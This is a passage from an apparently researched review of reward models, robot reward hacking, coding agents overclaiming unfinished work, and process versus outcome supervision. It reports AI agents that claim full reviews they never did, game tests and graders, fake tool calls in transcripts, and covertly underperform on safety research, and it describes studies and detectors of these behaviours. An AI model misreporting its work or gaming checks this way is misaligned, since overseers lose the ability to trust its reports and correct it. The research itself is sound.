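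### Removing credit for the wrong object

Some simple fixes for the drawer task failed. Training more gently only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer openings. Luo and colleagues also considered scoring each attempt under two instructions, one naming the middle drawer and one naming the top drawer, and using the difference as the reward, but that difference ranked wrong-drawer openings above successes.

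Changing the images worked. After each attempt, the researchers copied the simulator's state, moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, rendered the images again and gave them to the same Robometer model. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer in its starting position. The average score for attempts that opened the wrong drawer fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all attempts, while successful attempts still scored about 0.6.

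Training on these scores raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the rate of wrong-drawer openings by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as in the control. In the stacking placement where decoy stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts. Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not fix the problem, so the improvement came from the reset.

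Training failed under a cruder rule that gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than 1 mm. The starting policy had moved another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and under this rule successes fell to 25 out of 512.

Re-rendering requires a simulator that can restore every object and a list of the objects the robot is supposed to move. It wouldn't catch a mistake made with the right object, such as blocking the view of it with the robot's hand. It also removes evidence of damage. If the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the new images show the glass standing. Even in this experiment, the share of attempts, successful or not, that opened the upper drawer at all rose by 4.7 points, about the same as in the control.

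### Withholding reward when the score is uncertain

Other repairs try to detect when a progress score is unreliable. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cuts one video of a successful attempt into short overlapping clips. A model trained on ordinary videos, with no robot data, finds the clip that best matches the robot's latest movements. If that clip is 60% of the way through the video, the estimated progress is 0.6.

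The match must also be good enough. Before training, the system compares the demonstration's clips with one another to find the highest score each can reach. During training, a match with clip j counts only if its score is at least

$$\delta_j = \max_k g(r_j, r_k) - 0.5$$

where $g$ is the comparison score and $r_j$ and $r_k$ are clips of the demonstration. The robot gets a reward of 1 when a match passes this test and its progress exceeds the previous maximum for the attempt, and otherwise 0. It therefore can't earn anything by hovering, or by undoing a step and repeating it.

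Yang and colleagues used this reward to improve an existing robot policy on four real tasks. These are the successes out of 30 after 90 practice attempts:

| Task | Before training | Success reward only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand a container from one arm to the other | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt in three stages | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

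On the handover task, training with Robometer's scores was worse than giving no intermediate reward. RARM's intermediate rewards made the biggest difference on the shirt task, where complete successes were rare.

The evidence for the confidence test is weaker. Removing the test or making it too strict reduced success on both simulated tasks where the researchers tried this. They also compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. The failed attempt received 1.89 times as much reward as the successful one without the test, and half as much with it. That is a large improvement in one example, but half the reward is still a lot for a failure. Training in simulation included a separate reward for true success, and a person recorded the outcome of each real-world attempt, so RARM was never the only protection against false progress.

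The method assumes that failures look different from the demonstration. Opening the upper drawer instead of the middle one involves nearly the same movement, so it might pass the test. Yang and colleagues also expect trouble with details that cameras barely show, such as whether a grip is stable, and with repetitive tasks, where the same view occurs at several levels of progress. A robot may also get no reward for a good solution that differs from the demonstration.

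*Robo-Dopamine* looks for uncertainty by making two estimates of the same scene. The forward estimate $\Phi_F$ measures how far the scene has advanced from the start, and the backward estimate $\Phi_B$ works back from an image of the goal. The researchers observed that the two tend to agree on familiar scenes and diverge on unfamiliar ones. With $\bar\Phi$ as their average, the system computes a weight

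$$w = e^{-\alpha \Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{|\Phi_B - \Phi_F|}{\bar\Phi}$$

and moves its running progress estimate in proportion to w. With α set to 5 for illustration, estimates of 0.62 and 0.58 get a weight of 0.98. Estimates of 0.8 and 0.4, which have the same average, get 0.11, so the running estimate moves only about a ninth as far.

This check is optional, and the main ablation study didn't test it separately. The study tested a simpler averaging of three estimates, which gave 85.0% success on three real tasks, compared with 62.5 to 70.0% for any single estimate. Without potential-based shaping of the reward, success fell to 41.3%, and robots stopped in states that were nearly good enough.

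Both estimates come from the same model, so they can agree and both be wrong. If the model can't distinguish one drawer from another, its estimates may be 0.95 in both directions. This would be serious because the system also gives a completion reward automatically once estimated progress reaches 0.95, and potential-based shaping can't correct a completion reward given by mistake.

### Rewriting the instruction

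Gumbsch and colleagues left the reward model alone and improved the instruction it receives. They took three successful demonstrations of each simulated task and cut each one off at every possible moment, labeling the clips as finished or unfinished. A second model saw examples of wrong answers and proposed a new instruction. The system kept the proposal if it improved

$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips accepted}$$

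and repeated this for 100 rounds. The weights make false successes a hundred times as important as missed ones. An instruction that makes the model always answer no scores 1 out of a possible 1.01, so the team ran the search ten times from different starting points and kept the best result.

On a task of picking up and placing a can, the model accepted 26.1% of unfinished clips as finished when given the original instruction. The new instruction reduced this to zero, but the model then recognized only 68.8% of finished clips, down from 100%. In simulation, robots still learned better from the stricter reward. On a real task of putting a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction and matched the rate from training on a hand-written success test.

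However, the unfinished clips all came from successful demonstrations. The model can learn from them that picking up a nut isn't the same as placing it, but none shows an attempt with the wrong object or a hand blocking the camera. A perfect score on these clips therefore doesn't show that the model will recognize the failures a robot finds for itself. The search can also produce instructions that describe the scene wrongly but happen to work with the model, such as one that called a blue stick red. These may stop working if the lighting or the camera changes.

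Engineers can label a robot's own failures and use them to train a success classifier. Luo and colleagues trained a small one on 384 labeled drawer attempts, including some by robots that had trained on learned rewards. From the second starting policy, training on this classifier raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer openings, while training on Robometer's scores raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer openings by 3.8. Multiplying the two scores was no better than using the classifier alone. The labels came from the simulator, but for a physical robot a person could supply them by watching a few hundred videos. The classifier would work only for that task, and someone would have to label more attempts whenever training produced a new kind of failure.

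## Do software agents make unfinished work look finished?

A person can judge a robot's attempt by watching a short video, but few supervisors will read the thousands of commands and outputs that a coding agent leaves behind. Most rely on its final report, so the agent itself writes their main evidence of progress. An agent migrating a database can therefore raise the evaluator's progress score as much by reporting "all 41 tables converted" as by converting them.

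An agent overclaims when it reports work as done although its own record shows that it wasn't. This is narrower than being wrong. An agent that reads every file but misses a bug hasn't overclaimed, and neither has one that stops halfway and says so.

### File reviews that agents could have finished

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured overclaiming with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review jobs. Agents had to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review a cloud configuration (100), decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221), check a collection of mathematical proofs (240), and turn a software team's backlog into a plan (519). Each job ended with a one-page brief that also had to explain the scope of the agent's review. The prompts did not pressure agents to hide anything,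 and the tools worked. For the commercial models, all the files in a job fit into the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and the largest job filled 76% of the smallest window.

The researchers counted a file as touched if a tool had shown the agent at least one line found in no other file. The agent could open the file, search it, print many files at once, or delegate the reading to a subagent, a second agent that does part of the work. A file name in a directory listing didn't count. The rule is lenient, because an agent that saw one line of a 500-line file got credit for the file, and skipping the other 499 lines could never count as overclaiming. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

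A program did this counting. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was used only when some files remained untouched. It received the agent's final reply, the saved brief and the lists of touched and untouched files, and decided whether the agent had falsely claimed a full review, failed to mention the untouched files or disclosed them. The judge did not receive the tool calls, so it did not determine which files the agent had read. When the researchers ran it eight times on each incomplete review, all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a report made a false claim or only omitted the untouched files. This shows that the judge is consistent, though people might classify some reports differently.

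Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. Of those 774 reports, 80.4% were misleading, meaning that they either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The table shows six of the models and the total for all twelve:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Disclosed the gap | Misleading |
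|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 409 | 213 | 152 | 80% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In a subtler case, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but omitted that it had never opened 85 of them. Some agents did better on the same jobs. Claude Opus 5 ended one proof review by saying that the main gap in its account was the 113 proofs it had not read.

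The researchers also planted one to four defects in each job, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Unread files explain most of this difference. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received every relevant line, and 1.8% otherwise. Agents that disclosed a gap in their review missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many of these reports came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. But readers of those reports would at least know that the review was incomplete.

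Delegating to subagents improved the reviews more than the honesty of the reports. In 1,200 further runs with six models, the researchers required subagents in half and prohibited them in the rest. Requiring them reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 and raised the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, perhaps because the remaining gaps were smaller and easier for the agent to overlook. But the total number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 because fewer reviews were incomplete.

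These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large, nested collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. They developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus.

### Reports from ordinary work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. They drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each session that contained any, and kept the 435 that described work on a task. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and commands, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57.

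"Unfaithful" here is broader than overclaiming, since it includes claims that go beyond the evidence and wrong explanations of a bug. The 37% is also a share of all reports, while OverclaimBench's 80% is a share of incomplete reviews. OverclaimBench's figure for all reports is 55%.

To sort such claims into types, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported:

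| Type of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent raised a default search limit and promised complete results, but the website still used the old limit. |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10. |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent presented one possible cause of missing sound as the established cause. |
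| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as running and healthy, but the health check had covered the old version. |

Some claims belong to more than one type. Since a user had to notice each problem, errors that are hard to notice are probably underrepresented.

One case concerned a pull request, a proposed set of changes that waits for approval. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The user then saw that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried uploading again under the expected branch name, but the pull request didn't change. Eventually it found that it had been uploading to the project's main repository, while the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy. It uploaded the work there and confirmed that the pull request could be merged. The merge and the passing tests were real,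 so an evaluator looking for signs of work would have found many of them while the pull request still had conflicts.

Correcting such a claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 13 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median case took three messages and under six minutes.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then tested the results on cases the builders hadn't seen. The builders claimed completions that their own records contradicted in 6 of 42 final reports on agents built from scratch and 3 of 19 on agents tuned for a benchmark. In 13 of 33 runs that added features to existing products, the delivered agent itself reported outcomes that its logs or stored state contradicted. One delivered agent left four of its five required types of output empty in every test and still declared the run complete.

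The builders overclaimed less often than the agents in OverclaimBench, perhaps because they received scores on practice cases as they worked. But those scores could be misleading. Eleven of the agents built from scratch ended development with practice scores of at least 90 out of 100, then averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. Reading the code might not have revealed these failures either. A model judge rated the source code without running it. Excluding the weakest builder, agents that scored zero on the hidden cases received an average rating of 44.2, and the others 45.8. A builder can therefore report its practice results accurately and still give its user a wrong idea of the project's progress.

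### The argument that agents pursue apparent success

Ryan Greenblatt argues that such cases reflect a general tendency. His essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, mostly on large tasks that are hard to check. He found that the agents often skipped the harder parts, finished with a long list of accomplishments and mentioned problems only in passing, if at all.

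In one example, a user asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could be interrupted while running. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they tested the old code. The agent described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When the user asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

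Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects it comes from a jumble of habits that earned reward in training, especially on tasks where graders had trouble telling good work from work that looked good. He doesn't think the agents have a coherent plan to deceive or sabotage. He concedes that his use of the term is unusual and that several of his examples could be failures of skill.

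Greenblatt's readers disagreed about how worried to be. Some replied that current agents generally admit problems when asked directly and don't seem to pursue harmful aims across many situations, which is better than many people had feared. Greenblatt agreed about the admissions but was less sure that agents never deliberately cover up mistakes. Another objection was that much of the problem comes from a lack of ability, which companies have commercial reasons to fix. Some work also becomes easier to check with time. For example, a strategy memo is easier to judge after six months, when its predictions have come true or failed, so companies could train on that later evidence.

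If an agent, when asked directly, admits a gap between its report and its work, supervisors who rely on its reports should ask routinely. But an automated grader that reads only the first report will reward that report before anyone asks.

In early 2026, METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to complete them. On tasks that take people many hours, METR found that agents had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in some of the runs that looked successful. Counting every apparent success would therefore have overstated what those agents could do. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial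 scenarios.

### Does training cause it?

These studies examine models after training. To learn whether training causes the behavior, researchers would have to vary the training or compare a model at different stages of it.

Training could cause agents to make unfinished work look finished, because graders can reward only what they see. Suppose a grader reads only the final report, and gives 1 to a report that claims a full review and 0.6 to one that discloses a gap. A false claim then scores 0.4 more than an honest report of the same work. If the grader checks a share c of the reports and gives 0 for a false claim, the false claim scores 1 − c on average. Disclosing the gap then scores higher only if the grader checks more than 40% of reports. Human graders may also reward false claims, since they often misjudge convincing code and answers.

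Smyth and colleagues point out that agents could learn to overclaim even if graders never rewarded a false report. If the training tasks were easy enough, agents would always have done the work they reported, so the reward would never have distinguished doing the work from reporting it. The difference would appear only on longer jobs, where doing the work takes more effort. Catching false reports in training wouldn't help, because there would be none, so developers would need harder tasks.

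OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, made false claims about its own actions. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed these claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks, rewarded them for admitting failure, and reported that this mitigated the problem. OpenAI's diagnosis is more informative than an outsider's guess because the company could inspect its own graders. But the result shows only that rewards can reduce false claims, not that rewards caused them.

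Training on impossible tasks may also not help with tasks that are possible to finish. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench were released after this repair, yet 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, even though those reviews were possible to finish.

*Measuring reward-seeking via contrastive belief updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) provides more direct evidence on training. The researchers took versions of o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers favored another, then observed which preference its behavior matched. Later versions matched the grader's preference more. Because all the versions came from the same run, further training is the most likely explanation for the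 difference. However, the study covered only one run of one model and used beliefs that the researchers had instilled, and acting on a grader's preference isn't the same as falsely claiming to have read a file.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its newer models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company didn't find the exact cause.

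The evidence makes it likely that training can strengthen a preference for whatever satisfies a grader, but it is unknown how much of the overclaiming in OverclaimBench comes from that preference.

### Other explanations

One alternative explanation is that agents run out of context. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often reported a task as finished just before its context window filled up. Opus 4.6, whose window is five times as large, tended to stop later, but still well before the limit. In training, an agent that overran its window may have lost its work and its reward, which could have taught it to stop early. The commercial models in OverclaimBench could fit all the files in their context windows, so a full window can't explain the gaps there, though a learned tendency to stop early could. The researchers couldn't rule out context limits for the four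 models with publicly available weights.

Length penalties and short training tasks explain why an agent stops early and leaves files unread, but not why it fails to disclose that it stopped.

An agent may also be mistaken about its own work. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one faulty proof and asked it to approve it. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and then approved the proof. It also stated that it had checked every step and found each one justified, although the proof gave no justification for the faulty step. The researchers suggest that the model had recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the written proof. An agent could similarly mistake searching a folder for reading it.

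Mistakes of this kind probably contribute, but random mistakes should sometimes make an agent understate its work. In AgentSWE's audit, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which overstated completion, and none of the reports that admitted partial failure. Nine reports are few, but OverclaimBench's results also suggest that the errors aren't random. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, which would be strange if they had only lost count of a few files.

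A bias toward claiming success could also come from the human writing that language models learn from, rather than from graders. In that writing, a detailed project report usually follows finished work, and a model could pick up that association before any reinforcement learning. Testing the same model on jobs like OverclaimBench's before and after reinforcement learning would help separate the two explanations.

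### Checking reports against the record

A supervisor can check each of an agent's claims against the record of its work. Yang and colleagues automated this check with FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra. It receives the agent's report and the record of the work up to that point, then looks for the four types of unfaithful claim. In a test on 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Like the earlier judge in OverclaimBench, such a detector can give one verdict at the end, whereas a process reward model scores each step.

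FaithDetector caught, for example, a report of "infinite scroll" on a page where users had to press a button to load more. In one false alarm, it flagged a claim that an installer had created a certain file. The file hadn't existed before, and the installer normally creates it, but no later command had confirmed that it was there. The researchers accepted the claim in their labels. The detector and the labels may also share some errors, which the test wouldn't detect.

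The detector's access to the record matters. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers often gave a reasonable picture when he told them not to trust existing write-ups. But in other cases a persuasive write-up convinced them that an agent had succeeded when it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what type of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated and overstated their results could look better to a reviewer while accomplishing less.

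The agent also influences what gets recorded. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors, displayed only the lines containing the word "Checked", and reported "All clean." Those lines showed that the check had run, but not whether it had found anything, and a later check found a formatting error. A detector can flag the agent's claim as unsupported, but someone has to rerun the check to find out whether it is true.

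An agent that can falsify its record poses a more serious problem. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. The record is reliable only if it comes from a system the agent can't edit.

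Even an accurate record of what an agent did doesn't show how well it did it. In OverclaimBench, agents failed to report about one in six of the planted defects for which they had received every relevant line. Omissions are also hard to detect because there is no false sentence to check. The researchers could detect them because they had a complete list of the files. For the database migration, someone would need the number of customers in the old system. Without that number, the record could show that every conversion script ran but not that customers with accented names had disappeared.

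Training an agent on the results of such checks could teach it to write false claims that the detector misses. If the training penalizes only false claims, the agent could also learn to report less or hedge everything, so Yang and colleagues propose grading the work and the report separately. To test a grader, engineers would pair the same piece of work with an overstated report, an accurate one and an overly cautious one. The grade for the work should stay the same, and the accurate report should score best. The researchers haven't yet tested whether training on such feedback makes reports more accurate without reducing how much work gets done.

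## Is it safer to reward the steps or the result?

A team training the migration agent could test the finished database and reward the agent if the database passes. The team could instead have an evaluator go through the agent's work and reward each sound step.

Whoever writes the final test doesn't need to know how to do the migration. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chips, where engineers can reward a layout for low power consumption and small area, but judging each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge. The drawback is that an agent earns the reward however it passes the test. If the test only compares the number of customers before and after the migration, an agent that loses some records and invents others to replace them earns full reward.

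Rewarding steps lets evaluators hold the agent to methods they approve of. An evaluator who sees the agent invent a customer can mark that step down even if the final count is right. The feedback also shows where the work went wrong. But evaluators reward whatever seems sound to them, including a numbering scheme that will cause collisions later, and they may penalize a better method they don't recognize.

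Uesato and colleagues also argue that rewarding each action separately can remove an incentive to manipulate users. An assistant trained on users' total satisfaction can get more reward by steering them toward preferences that are easy to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it. This works only if the training algorithm credits each action with its own rating and ignores later ratings.

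### The case for supervising processes

Stuhlmüller and Byun made a broader case for rewarding steps in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written for Ought, the research organization behind the AI research assistant Elicit. They place AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, people divide a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning steps directly. At the other, developers optimize the whole system for its final results.

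Their short-term argument is that many important tasks, such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, provide no outcomes to train on. In the long term, they expect process-based systems to help avoid catastrophes caused by AI systems that game outcome measures.

One objection in the discussion of Ought's essay is that people have limited time to supervise and might do better to spend it specifying the outcome. For the database migration, this seems right. An engineer with a free day could write a test that compares every customer record, which would probably catch more mistakes than reviewing a day's worth of commands. But nobody can write such a test for a policy whose effects will appear in ten years. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

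Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, examined a version of the idea that he had heard from Holden Karnofsky, in which people train an AI on their approval of one step at a time. Byrnes was somewhat skeptical. As he understands it, the proposal relies partly on confining the AI while it thinks, and it isn't meant to be a complete solution to safety. Step ratings alone don't confine the AI. A coding agent can be rated on every command and still have access to the live customer database between ratings.

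### Two experiments with mathematics

The first thorough comparison used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Uesato and colleagues trained language models with 70 billion parameters and measured two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step, based on people's judgments of 200 solutions per model. For example, one model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer.

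In the last three rows of this table, a reward model helped select one of 96 solutions. In the first two, the most common answer was selected.

| How the model trained | How it selected a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own solutions with correct answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On solutions written by people | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
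| On its own solutions with correct answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| On solutions written by people | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| On solutions written by people | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on correct answers alone produced almost as many correct answers as training on people's solutions, but more of them came from faulty reasoning. The rates of faulty reasoning are uncertain because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if one was enough.

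Researchers trained the outcome reward model only on whether the final answer was correct, yet its predictions for each step agreed with people's labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for the model than calculating the answer. Using this model's scores as the reward, instead of the correct answer itself, reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may not carry over to other subjects, because in mathematics a wrong step rarely leads to a correct answer.

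*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used much more human feedback and harder problems, taken from the MATH dataset of competition problems. People labeled each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. They knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution. Most of the solutions they saw had wrong answers but high scores from the current reward model, so the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

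A process reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with 20 steps, each 98% likely to be correct, scores 0.67. When the model chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, it chose a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose a correct solution for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

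The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models, all trained on the same solutions. They used the large process reward model in place of human labelers. Process supervision again clearly outperformed outcome supervision. They called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better.

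Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards a line of thought that people endorse, but their experiment measured only performance. They did not train the model that wrote the solutions on the reward model's scores, so the experiment couldn't show whether such training would teach it to write steps that only look correct.

### What an agent's task lacks

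The mathematics problems in these datasets have known answers that a program can check. Each solution is fully written out, and later lines can't make a false line true. Researchers can also restart a solution from any line as often as they like, because writing a line changes nothing in the outside world.

An agent's actions are harder to label. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent on a website can click the wrong link and immediately go back, so it isn't clear that the click should count as an error. An agent that has to log in before posting a comment must leave the page where the comment belongs, which can look like a step backwards. Other actions can't be reversed. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of sending an email and deleting a file, either of which can make it impossible to retry from the same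 point.

In *ToolComp* (2025), annotators judged each step of tasks that involve several software tools. They marked a step correct if it was "a reasonable action towards achieving the final answer" and otherwise rewrote it before the model continued. These labels depend on what the annotator expects to help later, unlike labels on arithmetic steps, which depend only on the lines already written.

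Bad methods are also more useful outside mathematics. Uesato and colleagues expect outcome rewards to encourage sound methods less in other fields, where manipulating users, for example, can improve the ratings they give.

Agents are in one respect easier to supervise than models that only write out their reasoning, because the commands an agent runs are part of how it does the task. A written chain of reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, since most of the computation happens inside the network. Rewarding the written steps could improve the explanation without changing the method.

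### Correct steps and useful steps

A step can be correct without being useful, and Lightman and colleagues asked labelers to judge both. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step also had to bring the solution closer. Early in the project, labelers could continue a solution from neutral steps when no positive ones were available, and some solutions then kept adding reasonable remarks while making hardly any progress. Yet the final reward model selected solutions best when it counted neutral steps as positive, so it mainly measured correctness.

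Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed measuring usefulness instead. They have a second policy, called the prover and written μ, take over the solution before and after a step, and they measure how much its chance of success changes:

$$A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) = Q^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) - Q^{\mu}(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})$$

Here s_h is the problem together with the steps written so far, and a_h is the next step. Q^μ(s_h, a_h) is the prover's chance of reaching the correct answer after that step. The researchers estimate it by letting the prover finish the solution many times and counting the successes. If the prover succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts starting before the step and 12 of 20 starting after it, the step's progress is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

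The choice of prover matters. One simple prover is the model being trained, given K attempts and credited with a success if any of them is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. In the following example, a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time before the step, 30% after a useful step and 10% after a poor one:

| Prover | Success before the step | Progress from the useful step | Progress from the poor step |
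|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 20% | +10 points | −10 points |
| Best of 4 | 59% | +17 points | −25 points |
| Best of 32 | 99.9% | +0.1 points | −3.4 points |

With four attempts, the difference between the two steps is about twice as large as with one. With 32, the prover nearly always succeeds after either step, so the difference almost disappears. The difference is also small for a prover that rarely succeeds, because its chance of success stays near zero after any step. In tests where the scores guided a search through possible solutions, Setlur and colleagues found that a best-of-4 prover worked better than a best-of-2 or best-of-32 prover.

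The researchers add this progress, multiplied by a weight α, to the usual outcome reward. In the training update, a step taken by the learner's policy π is reinforced in proportion to

$$Q^{\pi}(s_h, a_h) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h)$$

If the prover were the learner with one attempt, the second term would only repeat the training signal from the outcome reward. With a separate prover, a useful step can earn credit even if the learner later ruins the solution.

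Setlur and colleagues trained models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Adding progress rewards improved test accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The smaller model was the better prover for both models, so the prover doesn't have to be stronger than the learner.

They also tried rewarding each step with a strong prover's chance of success rather than the change in that chance. The trained models learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve a rephrased problem, so each rephrasing earned a high reward. This is the same mistake as rewarding a robot with its full progress score for holding the ball above the box.

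Rewarding steps for their usefulness also gives up part of the original case for process supervision. Setlur and colleagues accept that a model may need to write trivial or even incorrect steps to reach a correct answer. Their method rewards any step that makes success more likely, whether or not people would endorse it.

### Scoring the steps of agents

AgentPRM applies a similar idea to agents. Xi and colleagues trained a process reward model to predict an action's promise (the chance of success after it) and its progress (the change in that chance from the previous action). They derived the labels from the final results of 16 attempts per task, using those results to estimate values for the earlier actions.

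The researchers mainly used these scores to guide a search. The agent proposed several actions at each step, and the system continued from those with the highest scores. These are the results for a model with 3 billion parameters and the widest search:

| Task | Outcome reward model | Process reward model, promise only | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a specified product in a simulated shop | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
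| Following instructions in a grid world | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| Crafting items from a set of ingredients | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

The shopping and crafting scores are success rates in percent, and the grid-world score is the average reward. Each test had only 90 to 100 tasks, so the small grid-world advantage over the promise-only model may be due to chance.

With the outcome reward model, searching more widely sometimes lowered the agent's success rate. For a smaller agent in the shop, success fell from 19.5% with the narrowest search to 8.0% with the widest, while with AgentPRM it rose from 30.5% to 62.5%. Xi and colleagues suggest that false positives or reward hacking may cause such declines. A wider search gives the agent more chances to find actions that the reward model overrates.

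Xi and colleagues also used AgentPRM as a reward in reinforcement learning on the grid-world and crafting tasks, where it led to steadier improvement than the other reward models. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a different system, also called AgentPRM, that trained small models to outperform GPT-4o on simulated household tasks. But Xi and colleagues limited the shopping agent to six rounds of interaction and the others to 20, far fewer than a database migration would take.

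Oh and colleagues obtain step scores without training a separate reward model. They compare an agent after reinforcement learning with an earlier version of the same model, called the reference:

$$A(s,a) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

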